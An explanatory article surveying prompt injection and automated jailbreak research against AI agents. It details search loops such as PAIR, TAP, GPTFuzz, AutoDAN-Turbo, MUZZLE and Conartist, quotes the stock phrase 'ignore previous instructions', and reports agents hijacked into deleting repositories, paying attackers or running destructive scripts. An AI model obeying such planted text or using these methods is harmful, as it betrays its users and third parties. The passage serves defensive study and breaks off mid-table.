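# Defending AI agents against automated, model-guided prompt injection and jailbreak attacks

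## Agents, jailbreaks and injected instructions

An AI agent is a language model that reads outside data and calls tools to carry out a task. It may search a mailbox, open web pages, run code or make a payment. Everything reaches the model as text, so anyone who can add to that text may be able to steer what it does next. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safety rules forbid. A prompt injection is text that contains an attacker's instructions, which conflict with those of the people the agent works for. People wrote the early examples of both by hand, but an attacker can now have a second language model write a prompt, try it on the target, score the reply and write another. Defenders try to break that cycle by blocking suspicious prompts, limiting how many an attacker can send, returning false results, training the agent to resist, or restricting what a hijacked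 agent can do.

### From a request to an action

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and generates the tokens that should come next. It needs ordinary software around it to take actions such as opening a mailbox, and the way this software assembles the model's input causes many of the security problems.

An email assistant, for example, might be able to read messages, search files and send mail. When a user asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the software combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool and the user's request into one text and passes it to the model. The model writes back a tool call, a short structured line that names a tool and its settings. In this case, the call fetches the unread messages. The software runs the call, adds the full wording of every message to the end of the text,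 and runs the model again on the longer text. The model may then call another tool, or write the summary and stop.

In symbols, at step *t* the model *M* receives

*x*ₜ = (*s*, *u*, *a*₁, *r*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *r*ₜ₋₁)

and produces the next action, *a*ₜ = *M*(*x*ₜ). Here *s* is the system prompt with the tool descriptions, *u* is the user's request, each *a* is an earlier action and each *r* is the result that came back. The developer wrote *s* and the user wrote *u*. Strangers may have written any part of any *r*. A sentence that arrived in an email at step 1 is still in the text at step 6, when the model is choosing whether to send a file to somebody.

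*Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes this input as a single undifferentiated sequence. Developers insert markers that show where the user's words begin or where a tool result ends, and they train models to give the marked parts different weight. But the markers are only more tokens in the same sequence, and the weighting is a tendency the model learned in training. No separate component enforces it, whereas a database can keep a query apart from the values a customer typed into a form. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) traces most of the attacks on AI systems it describes to this lack of separation between instructions and data.

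Developers also cannot just tell the model to ignore every instruction in its data, because users often want it to follow some of them. If a user says "Do what Anna asks in her last email", the assistant has to follow the instruction in that email and ignore a similar one in another message.

### Who writes the text and who suffers

Suppose two people want to misuse the email assistant. One, the chat attacker, has an account and types to the assistant directly. The other, the email attacker, has no account and can only email an employee whose assistant will read the message.

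The chat attacker might use a jailbreak, wrapping a request for a convincing scam letter in a story that gets past the model's safety rules. Or he might use a direct prompt injection, trying to override the company's instructions to its assistant, for instance by getting it to recite its system prompt or search folders it was told to leave alone. Check Point Research found that extracting the system prompt was the most common goal in the attacks it reviewed in late 2025. The email attacker uses indirect prompt injection: he hides instructions in data that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. An injection surface is any place where an attacker can write such text. For this assistant, the surfaces include messages, shared files and calendar invitations. Google, writing about the assistant in its Workspace office software, also includes the agent's tools.

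| Attack | Who writes the text | How it reaches the model | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The person using the model | Usually as a typed prompt | Third parties, such as the targets of a scam |
| Direct prompt injection | The person using the agent | As a typed prompt | The operator, whose instructions the text overrides |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider | Inside data or tools that the agent reads | The user, and anyone whose data or money the agent can reach |

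Security writers do not always distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection. In a study of web pages from April 2026, Google described direct injection as a user jailbreaking a chatbot, and Check Point Research wrote that most jailbreaking works by direct injection. The two overlap, since one typed prompt can do both. The distinction still matters in practice because safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and an injected request can look harmless. A request to forward last month's invoices to an outside address, for example, is routine for an email assistant but harmful when it comes from an attacker instead of the user.

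The same channel can carry either a jailbreak or an indirect injection. Coding agents such as Claude Code read certain instruction files at the start of every session and treat the contents as authoritative. Check Point Research described a breach of Mexican government agencies in which the attacker pasted hacking instructions into such a file for his own agent. This was a jailbreak because he was the agent's user. If he had planted the same kind of file in a project that somebody else would open, it would have been an indirect injection.

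### Access, success and adaptation

An attacker with black-box access can send inputs to a system and observe the outputs. An attacker with white-box access also has the model's weights, and can use them to calculate how a small change in the prompt would shift the output. The chat attacker normally has black-box access. The email attacker often has less, because the assistant replies to the employee, and the attacker sees nothing unless the assistant does something visible from outside.

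The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals that an attacker achieves. If a tester sets 50 goals for the email attacker and he reaches 20 of them, the ASR is 40%, whether each goal took him one attempt or two hundred. The ASR also depends on how success is judged. A model that reads the assistant's replies may count "I have sent the file" as a success even when the mail server's log shows that no file was sent. Success rates measured with different judges or different numbers of attempts should not be ranked together.

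In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the attack with knowledge of the defence. If a filter checks for the phrase "ignore previous instructions", an attacker who knows this will use different wording. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights, only some idea of what the filter checks for. A defence that stops a fixed list of old prompts may therefore fail quickly against a person or program trying to get round it.

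Researchers run many of their tests on shared collections of tasks. AdvBench (Andy Zou and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a chat model complies with a list of harmful requests. HarmBench (Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider set of harmful behaviours and includes a classifier trained to detect whether an attack succeeded. AgentDojo (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent tools and tasks in simulated settings such as an office or a bank, plants instructions in the data, and checks the state of the simulation to see whether the agent carried them out. Because AdvBench and HarmBench test chat models for forbidden content, a good result on either does not show that the same defence would stop the email attacker.

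### Injection in the wild in 2026

Public web pages are the easiest place to look for injected instructions, and much of the evidence on real attacks comes from them. For its April study, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a monthly snapshot of two to three billion pages. Its analysts first searched for familiar phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the hits were research papers, blog posts and articles about prompt injection, so the analysts had the Gemini model classify whether the text looked out of place on its page, then checked the results by hand.

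In some of the remaining cases, site owners had hidden prank instructions telling AI readers to change their tone. Other owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context or to recommend their business over its rivals. One page was designed to lure agents to a second page that streams endless text. Google also found attempts to steal data or delete the files on a user's machine. It judged these crude and did not find attackers making significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category still grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave only the relative growth, so it is hard to judge how much the increase matters.

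For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.2 billion URLs and validated about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one URL in a hundred thousand. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page code that a browser does not display, such as comments and metadata. The team also tested whether such instructions work, in 5,200 controlled experiments on 13 models. Compliance was at most 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text, and was lower when the input preserved the page's structure.

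Agents with payment tools are a more worrying case. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the security company Zscaler found two live websites that tried to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. One posed as the download page for a programming library and contained hidden step-by-step instructions for paying a "license fee". Zscaler tested 26 models in a sandboxed agent with browsing and payment tools, and four of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, made the payment. The attacker's real wallet had received some money, but not in the amount the page requested, so it is unclear whether the page had deceived a real victim.

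The same gap between attempts and confirmed harm appears in other reports. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, describes a scam advertisement with a hidden prompt telling AI reviewers to approve it. The team catalogued 22 techniques that attackers were using on live sites to build and hide such prompts, but knew of no confirmed case in which one had fooled an ad-checking agent in actual use. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, a firm called Forever Security found a file planted in the downloads folder of a customer's machine. It contained instructions for coding agents to install malware and send out session tokens. The firm says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage and later reproduced it on both Codex and Claude Code.

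Attackers also plant instructions for agents in the tools themselves. Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that prompt injection or tool poisoning appeared in 22% of the MCP servers that Ox had flagged as suspicious. The share among all MCP servers is presumably much smaller.

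Web crawls don't cover private mail, which is where the email attacker works. Check Point Research has telemetry from inside organisations, and in a July report more alarming than the others, it claimed that prompt injection had moved from demonstration to routine use. It based that claim partly on the count by Khodayari and colleagues, so the claim is not independent of the web studies. The new evidence is that detections of long malicious prompts rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of everything observed. Long prompts are typical of agents that process documents and web pages, and Check Point called the pattern "consistent with" indirect injection. That wording is about right, because a long document also gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm, as Google's first round of hits illustrates.

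### Planted text and automated search

Criminals have begun to sell prompt-injection tools. *Notes from Underground*, published by the email-security company Proofpoint at the end of July 2026, describes subscriptions from about $150 a month for programs that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with injected instructions. Calendar invitations suit email attackers because they can enter the victim's calendar without anyone accepting them, and an assistant may then summarise them unprompted. Proofpoint called the methods experimental and doubted whether an agent would process the text in one of the sample PDFs. Later press accounts add little. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) relies on the same post and notes that Proofpoint had not established wide exploitation.

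A generator of this kind automates the writing of emails, but Proofpoint does not describe any part that tests an email on an agent, scores the result and revises the wording. On the web, Google found one elaborate promotional prompt that an automated marketing suite had seemingly produced, and the code on the fake library page that Zscaler found has the heavy commenting typical of AI-written programs. These are signs that a machine may have written the prompt and the code, but not that it tested and revised them. Khodayari and colleagues found that a small number of recurring templates account for most injections, which looks more like copying than like a search tailored to each target.

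Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that the security company Forcepoint found a widely distributed test prompt, possibly intended to identify vulnerable AI systems before a more serious attack. If so, attackers would be using the test results to guide their next step, though a person could do this without a model. Forcepoint also thought that templates shared across sites pointed to "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation".

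Criminals have the means to go further. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Bitsight analysts followed 16 underground forums from February to August and found a 67% rise in mentions of AI agents, indirect injection and MCP. They also found a seller offering an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen keys to commercial models, so the keys' owners pay for its use. The tool scans ordinary computers for weaknesses and does not write injections, but somebody who can run it at another person's expense can also afford many attempts against an agent.

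The public record for 2026 contains good evidence of planted text, fair evidence of tools that mass-produce it, and close to no evidence of criminals using models to search for injections that work. The scans may be poorly suited to finding such a search, because Google and Forcepoint both looked for stock phrases, which an adaptive attacker avoids. An attacker could also run the search privately against his own copy of the email assistant and send only the message that worked. Anyone who found that message would see a single planted instruction and no trace of the hundreds of failed attempts.

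## How an automated attack searches for a working prompt

Since 2023, researchers have published programs that search for attack prompts, mainly to find weaknesses in chat models before criminals do. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) describes a loop that covers most of these programs. Attackers can use the same loop against agents, but the test results below all come from chat models without tools.

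### The loop, step by step

The attacker starts with a few templates, which may be old jailbreaks or ideas for new ones, and runs one or more cycles. In each cycle, the attacker can make *N* attempts (the query budget) and properly check *K* claimed successes (the verification budget).

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Create a prompt | The templates and any candidates from this cycle | A new prompt, *p* |
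| Query the target | *p* | The reply, *r*, after any defence has passed or replaced it |
| Score the reply | *p* and *r* | A score, *s*, from the attacker's judge |
| Keep or discard | *s* and the cycle's threshold, τ | A new candidate (*p*, *r*, *s*) if *s* ≥ τ, otherwise nothing |
| Select and verify | All the candidates from the cycle | Up to *K* checked candidates, some of which may be verified successes |
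| Update the templates | The old templates, the candidates and the verified successes | Templates for the next cycle |

The first four steps run *N* times per cycle and the last two run once, so the attacker sends at most *G* × *N* prompts and makes at most *G* × *K* checks over *G* cycles. He can postpone all checking until the final cycle.

The reply in the second step is *r* = *F*(*V*(*p*)), where *V* is the target model and *F* is the defence around it. The attacker sees only *r*. If the model writes a harmful answer and a filter replaces it with a refusal, the judge scores the refusal, and the attacker may not be able to tell that the prompt worked on the model itself.

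Attackers often set the threshold low in early cycles because few early prompts work completely and the program can build on partial results. However, a low threshold lets through more replies that the judge has scored too high.

*K* is usually small because a proper check takes a person's time. Soosahabi and Namsani restrict their analysis to attacks where checking is slow or expensive. Some attackers can easily confirm every attempt, for instance by watching for a stolen file to arrive on their own server, so they need a judge much less.

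### Three rounds against a dummy password

Suppose a company puts a dummy password in a test bot's instructions and tells the bot never to reveal it. A tester then runs an attack program that makes four attempts per round (*N* = 4). The judge scores each reply from 1 to 10, and the login page accepts one try per round (*K* = 1).

In round 1 the threshold is 3. The program sends a plain request for the password, a request inside a story, a request to translate the bot's instructions, and a question about which subjects the bot must avoid. The bot refuses the first three, and each refusal scores 1. It answers the question by explaining that it holds a password it may not share. The judge gives this answer a 4, so the program keeps only the question.

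In round 2 the threshold rises to 5. The attacking model writes four variations on the question. Two get refusals and one gets general advice about choosing passwords, which scores 3. The last gets a description of the password's length and the kind of characters in it, which scores 6, so that variation becomes the template for the next round.

In round 3 the threshold is 8. The program asks for more details in four different ways, and two of the replies contain a complete string that looks like a password. The judge gives both replies a 10, although the bot made up one of the passwords. The program can try only one on the login page. If it picks the real password, it has a verified success after twelve queries and one check. If it picks the invented one, the round ends with nothing verified, even though one of the candidate prompts worked.

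### Rewriting from feedback: PAIR and TAP

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao, Robey and colleagues introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), is close to the password example. One language model acts as the attacker. Its instructions contain the goal, some examples, and one of three approaches: role-play, an appeal to logic or an appeal to authority. After each failure, the program adds the prompt, the reply and the judge's score to the attacking model's chat history. The attacking model then writes a short assessment of what to improve, followed by a new prompt. The target receives each prompt with no record of the earlier ones.

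Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel for at most three rounds each, which caps the search at 90 queries per request. They tested 100 harmful requests and used Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe content, to judge which attempts succeeded. PAIR succeeded on 88% of the requests against Vicuna, a small open model, 73% against Gemini Pro and 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2. Successful attacks on GPT-4 took about 24 queries on average. GCG, an older white-box method, uses the target's weights to choose which tokens to change. It needed roughly 256,000 queries per request and could attack only the open models.

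It is less clear how much of PAIR's success comes from feedback. Most successes came in the first or second round, and when conversations ran past 50 rounds, the attacking model got stuck repeating itself. In a separate test on Vicuna, removing the written assessments lowered the success rate from 93% to 87%, while removing the examples lowered it to 76%. PAIR seems to gain more from good examples and many different starts than from long refinement. GPT-3.5 did worse as the attacking model than two smaller open models, perhaps because its safety training interfered.

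TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) makes more use of the scores. In *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), the attacking model writes four versions of each prompt kept from the previous round. A second model discards any that have drifted from the original request, and the program sends the rest to the target. It scores the replies from 1 to 10 and stops if one scores 10. Otherwise, it keeps the ten prompts whose replies scored highest for the next round.

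*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), which builds on TAP, describes it as a beam search, a standard way of exploring a tree while keeping only a limited number of branches. If *S*ₜ is the set of prompts that survive round *t*, and *C*ₜ is the set of on-topic rewrites made from them, then

*S*ₜ₊₁ = the *W* prompts in *C*ₜ with the highest scores.

In the original tests, *W* was 10, so a round could involve up to 40 queries, and the search could run for ten rounds. PAIR is the special case with one rewrite per prompt and no pruning.

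TAP jailbroke GPT-4o on 94% of 50 AdvBench requests, as judged by GPT-4, using about 16 queries per request. PAIR succeeded on 78% with about 40 queries per request. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP's lead was wider, at 60% to 24%, but it used about 116 queries per request to PAIR's 55. Both methods again had little success against Llama 2.

Mehrotra and colleagues also tested TAP with parts removed to see what each contributed. On GPT-4 Turbo, the full method had an 84% success rate and used 22.5 queries on average. Without branching, the success rate fell to 48%, even though the team repeated the search up to 40 times to make up for the lost attempts. Without the off-topic check, it was 72% and the average rose to 55.4 queries, partly because off-topic prompts could displace useful ones from the ten kept each round. These results are better evidence than PAIR's that choosing among scored attempts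 helps, at least when each round produces several.

### Reusing what worked: GPTFuzz and AutoDAN-Turbo

PAIR and TAP start a new search for every request. GPTFuzz instead searches for templates that work on many requests. Each template has a blank where the harmful question goes. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapts this method from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it large numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes.

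The program starts with 77 jailbreak templates that people had written and shared online. It picks one and has ChatGPT write a new template in the same style, combine it with another template, add to it, shorten it or rephrase it. The program then inserts a question into the new template and sends the result to the target. A small classifier, which the team trained on 7,700 replies they had labelled by hand, labels the target's reply as a success or a failure. The program adds successful templates to the pool and discards the rest.

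The program also has to decide which template to alter next. One simple approach gives each template the score

*r̄* + *c*√(2 ln *t* / (*n* + 1)),

where *r̄* is its average success so far, *n* is how often the program has picked it, *t* is the total number of rounds, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours templates that have worked and the second favours those that have had few chances. Yu and colleagues found that this could still spend too long on one successful family of templates, so they arranged the templates in a family tree, gave smaller rewards to long lines of descent, and sometimes stopped at an older template instead of its newest descendant. On Llama 2 the best template from this version worked for 60% of 100 questions, compared with 37% when the program picked templates at random.

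Good starting templates saved many queries. One test used 46 questions that none of the original templates could get Llama 2 to answer, with a limit of 500 queries for each. GPTFuzz succeeded on all 46 when it started from the five strongest templates, and needed about 22 queries on average. When it started only from templates that had never worked on Llama 2, it succeeded on 21 and needed about 359. So an attacker can still make use of a template that a model has learned to refuse.

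*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a strategy as any text that raises the judge's score when the attacker adds it. Its program searches the log for pairs of attempts where one scored higher than the other, and a language model writes a name and short definition for the difference. The program stores the name and definition under a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the reply to the weaker prompt.

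When the target gives an unsatisfactory reply, the program finds the most similar stored replies and retrieves the strategies that produced the largest gains after them. If the best gain was above 5 points, the attacking model gets that strategy alone. If the gains were between 2 and 5, it gets several strategies to combine, and if they were all below 2, it gets the strategies as ones to avoid. Even a refusal is useful, because the program uses its wording to select what to try next.

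Building the library can take many queries. After a warm-up on 50 requests, the program went through all 400 HarmBench requests five times, with up to 150 attempts at each request per pass, which allows as many as 300,000 queries before the final test. That test reused requests from this stage, but the success rate fell by less than four percentage points when the team switched to new ones.

| Method | What it carries forward | Who decided success | Query budget in the original tests | A result from those tests |
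|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Earlier prompts, replies and scores | Llama Guard | 90 per request | 48% on GPT-4 |
| TAP | The ten highest-scoring prompts | GPT-4 | Ten rounds of up to 40 per request | 90% on GPT-4 |
| GPTFuzz | Templates that worked at least once | The team's own classifier | 50,000 for 100 questions | 60% on Llama 2 with the best template |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | A library of strategies | HarmBench's classifier | 150 per request, after the library was complete | 88.5% on GPT-4 Turbo |

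The results in the table come from different tests, so they don't rank the methods. Liu and colleagues ran three of the methods on the same HarmBench requests with the same classifier. Averaged over eight models, the attack success rate was 22.8% for PAIR, 26.0% for TAP and 57.7% for AutoDAN-Turbo. They gave the other methods the same total number of iterations, but the comparison isn't independent because they developed AutoDAN-Turbo. Its success rate on Claude 2.1 was only 1.6%, so a large budget did not guarantee success.

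### Attacks that build up over a conversation

In a multi-turn attack, the target sees the whole conversation, and the attacker approaches the goal gradually. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and uses summaries of the replies to write each follow-up. X-Teaming uses language models to devise a range of conversation strategies, then revises individual messages that don't work well enough.

Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *D-Judge*, set out how the judge steers such an attack. At each turn the attacker sends a message *m* and gets a reply *a*. The judge compares the reply with the goal and returns a score *s* and a comment *c*. If the score is too low, another model, *U*, rewrites the message:

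*a* = *V*(*m*), (*s*, *c*) = *J*(*a*, goal), *m*′ = *U*(*m*, *a*, *s*, *c*).

The attack moves on from turn *i* when its score beats every earlier turn:

*s*ᵢ > max(*s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ₋₁).

The program also moves to the next turn if it runs out of rewrites for the current one, and it ends in success when any reply gets the maximum score. With the password bot, the tester might ask about the bot's job, then about the information it looks after, then about the password. If the replies score 2, 4 and 4, the third message has made no progress, so the program rewrites it until a reply scores at least 5 or the rewrites run out.

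Gong and colleagues tested how much X-Teaming depends on this rule by relaxing it in attacks on GPT-4o. They let a few turns end without a rewrite even though the score had not improved, and the attack succeeded less often as they allowed more of these turns. They conclude that X-Teaming relies on a dependable series of rising scores. That is plausible, but relaxing the rule also meant fewer rewrites, so some of the drop in success may reflect fewer attempts.

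### Reasoning models as attackers

The methods described so far need considerable software to manage prompts, scores and histories. A reasoning model, which works through a problem in a hidden draft before it answers, can do much of this itself. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested four such models as attackers. Each was given a goal and the same set of instructions, then left to talk to a target for ten turns with no outside judge guiding the conversation. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 scored the replies for harm, although Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 were also targets, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was also an attacker. Only the top score, for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow, counted as a success.

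The study's headline success rate is 97.14% on 70 harmful requests, but this counts a request as successful if any of the four attackers got any of the nine targets to comply. The rates for individual attackers, which also appear to count success against any of the nine targets, were 90% for DeepSeek-R1, 87% for Grok 3 Mini, 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 13% for Qwen3 235B. Qwen3 often explained its plan to the target, or dropped the attacker role and argued for safety.

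The targets' vulnerability varied just as much. With all four attackers pooled, DeepSeek-V3 gave a fully harmful answer to 90% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61%, the reasoning model o4-mini to 34% and Claude 4 Sonnet to about 3%. When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the same requests directly, no target gave a fully harmful answer to more than about 4% of them. The conversations clearly made a difference, and the attacker needed no special skill to start one. The result for Claude 4 Sonnet suggests that better attackers do not automatically defeat a well-trained target, although all the models tested were from 2025 or earlier.

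More recent tests of the older methods have used even older targets. In 2026 Soosahabi and Namsani ran PAIR, GPTFuzz and AutoDAN-Turbo on 50 AdvBench goals against Vicuna and a version of Llama 3 with its refusals suppressed. Llama Guard screened both models' replies and replaced harmful ones with refusals. PAIR and GPTFuzz had up to 50 iterations per goal, and AutoDAN-Turbo had up to 20 epochs. Two other models checked the claimed successes, and the researchers settled disagreements by hand.

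GPTFuzz had 10 verified successes out of 50 on each target, and PAIR had 5 on each. AutoDAN-Turbo had 3 on Vicuna and 8 on the altered Llama 3. These rates are far below those in the original papers, but the targets had a filter, the budgets were different, and the checks were stricter than the attackers' own judges, which had counted as many as 23 successes in a single set of 50. AutoDAN-Turbo may also have done worse than GPTFuzz because its run was short. The results are weak evidence of how any of the three would do against a leading model of 2026.

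### Replaying prompts on other models

An attack transfers when a prompt found on one model also works on another. This helps an attacker who can query the target only a few times, because he can do the trial and error on his own model. If that model has open weights, he can also use white-box methods such as GCG, which require access to the weights, even if he can't get the target's.

Prompts that read as ordinary language have generally transferred better between models than the strings of odd tokens that GCG produces. Chao and colleagues replayed the PAIR prompts that had worked on Vicuna and found that 27% also worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% for GCG. They suggest that models trained on similar data share weaknesses in how they respond to meaning. Of the PAIR prompts that had worked on GPT-4, 71% also worked on Vicuna, but almost none worked on Llama 2 or Claude. The pattern was similar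 for TAP. Of 42 prompts that had succeeded on GPT-4 Turbo, 34 also succeeded on GPT-4o, 6 on Claude 3 Opus and none on Llama 2.

An attacker can also search directly for prompts that transfer to other models. Yu and colleagues tested each new GPTFuzz template on three models, using up to 80,000 queries in total, and kept those that worked at least once on any of the three. They then tried the five best templates on new questions and other models, counting a question as answered if any of the five worked. The success rate was above 90% on Claude 2 and above 60% on GPT-4.

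GPTFuzz's Claude 2 figure needs some caution. In the HarmBench results that Liu and colleagues list for Claude 2, none of the eight baselines, including PAIR and TAP, scored above 5%, and AutoDAN-Turbo scored 3%. GPTFuzz was tested on different questions, with five tries at each, and its classifier counted answers that came with warnings as successes. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

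Strategies may transfer to new targets better than exact wording does, because the attacking model can adapt them. Liu and colleagues built a library of 21 strategies by attacking the smallest Llama 2 model, then used it unchanged on other models. With the same attacking model, the success rate was 27.5% on the original target, 41.3% on Llama 3 70B and 48% on Gemini Pro. The other targets were easier to begin with, so the higher rates do not mean that the strategies became more effective. PAIR, which has no library, achieved 43% on Gemini Pro in the same paper, though with a different attacking model.

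Soosahabi and Namsani treat a replayed prompt as a search with *N* = 1. If the prompt would always produce a harmful reply from the undefended model, its chance of success is β_D(1 − β_A), where β_D is the chance that the defence misses the harmful reply and β_A is the chance that the attacker's judge fails to recognise it. If the defence misses 5% of harmful replies and the judge recognises 90% of those that get through, the chance of success is 4.5%, or 5% if the attacker checks the result directly. A failed replay can become the first template in a new search against the real target and may save the attacker many of the early attempts.

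## How the search is aimed at agents that read outside data and use tools

PAIR and similar programs send a prompt to a chat model and get a reply straight away. An attacker who targets an agent through its data must learn which tools the agent has, choose an injection surface, place his text there, wait for the agent to read it, and then work out what the agent did. He also has a narrower goal. As Chen, Zhang and Tramer point out in *Learning to Inject* (2026), a jailbreak needs only general compliance from the model, whereas an injection needs a specific tool call with correct parameters. For example, the email attacker gets nothing if the assistant forwards the invoices to a misspelt address.

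*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) claimed to present the first automated search for indirect injections, and later programs have automated most of the surrounding work. Nearly all the results below come from tool-using agents running in sandboxes with simulated websites, mailboxes and files.

### Where an injection can fail

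An injection succeeds only if the agent reads the text, adopts the goal in it and completes that goal:

P(success) = P(read) × P(adopt | read) × P(complete | adopt).

Suppose the email attacker writes to 100 employees. Their assistants read 50 of the messages, adopt the goal in 20 and complete it in 10. Of the 90 failed attempts, 50 needed a surface the assistants would read, 30 needed better wording, and 10 needed clearer directions for using the tools. An attacker who sees only whether the invoices arrive can't tell these failures apart, and may spend weeks rewording a message that no assistant has opened.

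### MUZZLE: studying the agent's ordinary run

Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026) built *MUZZLE*, a program that attacks web agents, which operate a browser on a user's behalf. The person running MUZZLE supplies an ordinary task for the agent, such as replying to open issues in a code repository, along with the logins it needs and a list of harmful goals, such as deleting the repository. MUZZLE then works in three phases.

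In the reconnaissance phase, the agent carries out the ordinary task on an unmodified copy of the site while a network proxy records all traffic between the agent and its language model. One model condenses the record into a list of steps. Another picks page elements that could carry an injection and scores each from 0 to 1. An element scores higher if the agent is likely to see it, if an ordinary user can edit it, and if it has room for a long instruction. MUZZLE also has the agent carry out each harmful goal openly, as a separate task, to identify the pages and buttons involved.

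In the attack synthesis phase, MUZZLE puts a placeholder in the highest-scoring element and runs the ordinary task again. It saves the first request to the agent's language model that contains the placeholder, which shows where planted text will appear in the model's input and what will surround it. An attacking model then writes candidate instructions, using a modified version of PAIR. MUZZLE swaps each candidate into the saved request and sends it to the agent's model. If that model's next step departs from the user's task, the candidate is promising. This test takes one model call, whereas a complete run requires starting a browser and clicking through the site.

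In the reflection phase, MUZZLE plants the chosen text and runs the whole agent. A judge model labels the run a success if the agent completed the harmful goal, partial if it adopted the goal but didn't complete it, and a failure otherwise. The operator can add a firmer check, such as confirming that the repository's page no longer exists. After a failure, the judge looks for the planted text in the run's record. If the agent saw the text and ignored it, MUZZLE writes a new version. If the text never reached the model or was cut short, MUZZLE tries the next element.

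Syros and colleagues tested MUZZLE on a code host, a forum, a marketplace and a database manager, with ten harmful goals. They used two agents, BrowserUse and Agent-E, and ran BrowserUse on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B. They report 44 successful attacks in 100 runs, and a person verified each success. Many of these successes repeat the same goal on the same site.

The BrowserUse agent running GPT-4o adopted the harmful goal in 43 of 55 runs but completed it in only 18. GPT-4o often returned to the user's task partway through, especially before an irreversible step such as a deletion. GPT-4.1 was less likely to do so. On the forum, it adopted the harmful goal in 10 of 15 runs and completed it in all 10.

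The agent's design also affected the results. Agent-E has one component that plans and another that controls the browser. On the code host, Agent-E completed the harmful goal in 7 of 15 runs, compared with 3 of 15 for BrowserUse. Its planner receives only a yes or no after each step, so it cannot detect when the browser component is doing something else.

Comments and replies were the best injection surfaces. Any user can post them, and the agent tends to read them during its task. New forum posts did badly because they sank down the feed before the agent reached them.

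Nine of MUZZLE's 18 successes on GPT-4o came in the first round. The other nine came only after it had analysed at least one failure, so the feedback seems to help. In a small test with reflection switched off, attacks placed in a random or fixed page element never worked. Attacks in well-chosen elements also failed when they used plain or template wording. MUZZLE succeeded in two of five runs when it chose both the element and the wording.

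These samples are small, and none of the agents had a dedicated defence against injection. Syros and colleagues also compared MUZZLE's texts with a fixed template from an earlier benchmark, WASP. MUZZLE's texts succeeded in 86.7% of 30 runs and the template in 20%. But they tested only goals MUZZLE had already achieved, so 86.7% measures how reliably a known attack works again, not how often MUZZLE finds one.

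### Conartist: making the harmful step part of the job

*Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the harmful action look like part of the user's task, whereas MUZZLE's instructions pull the agent away from that task. It targets computer-using agents, which work with files, email, command lines and graphical programs as well as web pages. In an early trial, an agent refused to run a script that deleted files. The team then planted a false error in a log, along with a document that presented the script as the repair, and the agent ran the script.

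Conartist has an offline stage and an online stage. Offline, the attacker works on his own copy of the agent and can read its trace, the record of its messages, tool calls and results. The program runs several ordinary tasks and calculates how widely the agent uses each file, message or page:

coverage = tasks in which the agent reads the resource ÷ all tasks tried.

The search keeps the resources that have enough coverage and that an outsider could edit. For an email assistant, these would include a message in the inbox but not a private settings file.

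The program then plants what Rong and colleagues call a deceptive premise, a false but plausible fact relevant to the user's task. Later it plants a step that relies on this premise, so that the harmful action seems to follow from it. The program uses a set of rules to track which premises it has used and which objections the agent has raised, and to recommend what to do next, while a language model writes the text. If the agent becomes suspicious, the program changes the story or moves it to a different place. Rong and colleagues found that the attacker can sometimes exploit even the checks a suspicious agent makes. The program saves what it learns as reusable strategies.

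Online, the program no longer has access to the trace. It selects a stored strategy that fits the situation and has a good record, places the text, and waits for a signal the attacker can observe, such as a visit to a link the attacker controls. If no signal arrives within a set time, it tries another surface.

Most of the tests used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in 576 cases built around 80 user tasks. Another 24 cases used a simulated Reddit site, where the agent worked through a graphical interface. Rong and colleagues compared the state of the environment before and after each attack, and counted an attack as successful only if the harmful effect had occurred. They adapted MUZZLE to both settings and gave each method up to three attempts per case.

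| Target model | Test | Conartist's ASR | Adapted MUZZLE's ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | OpenClaw | 32.1% | 17.7% |
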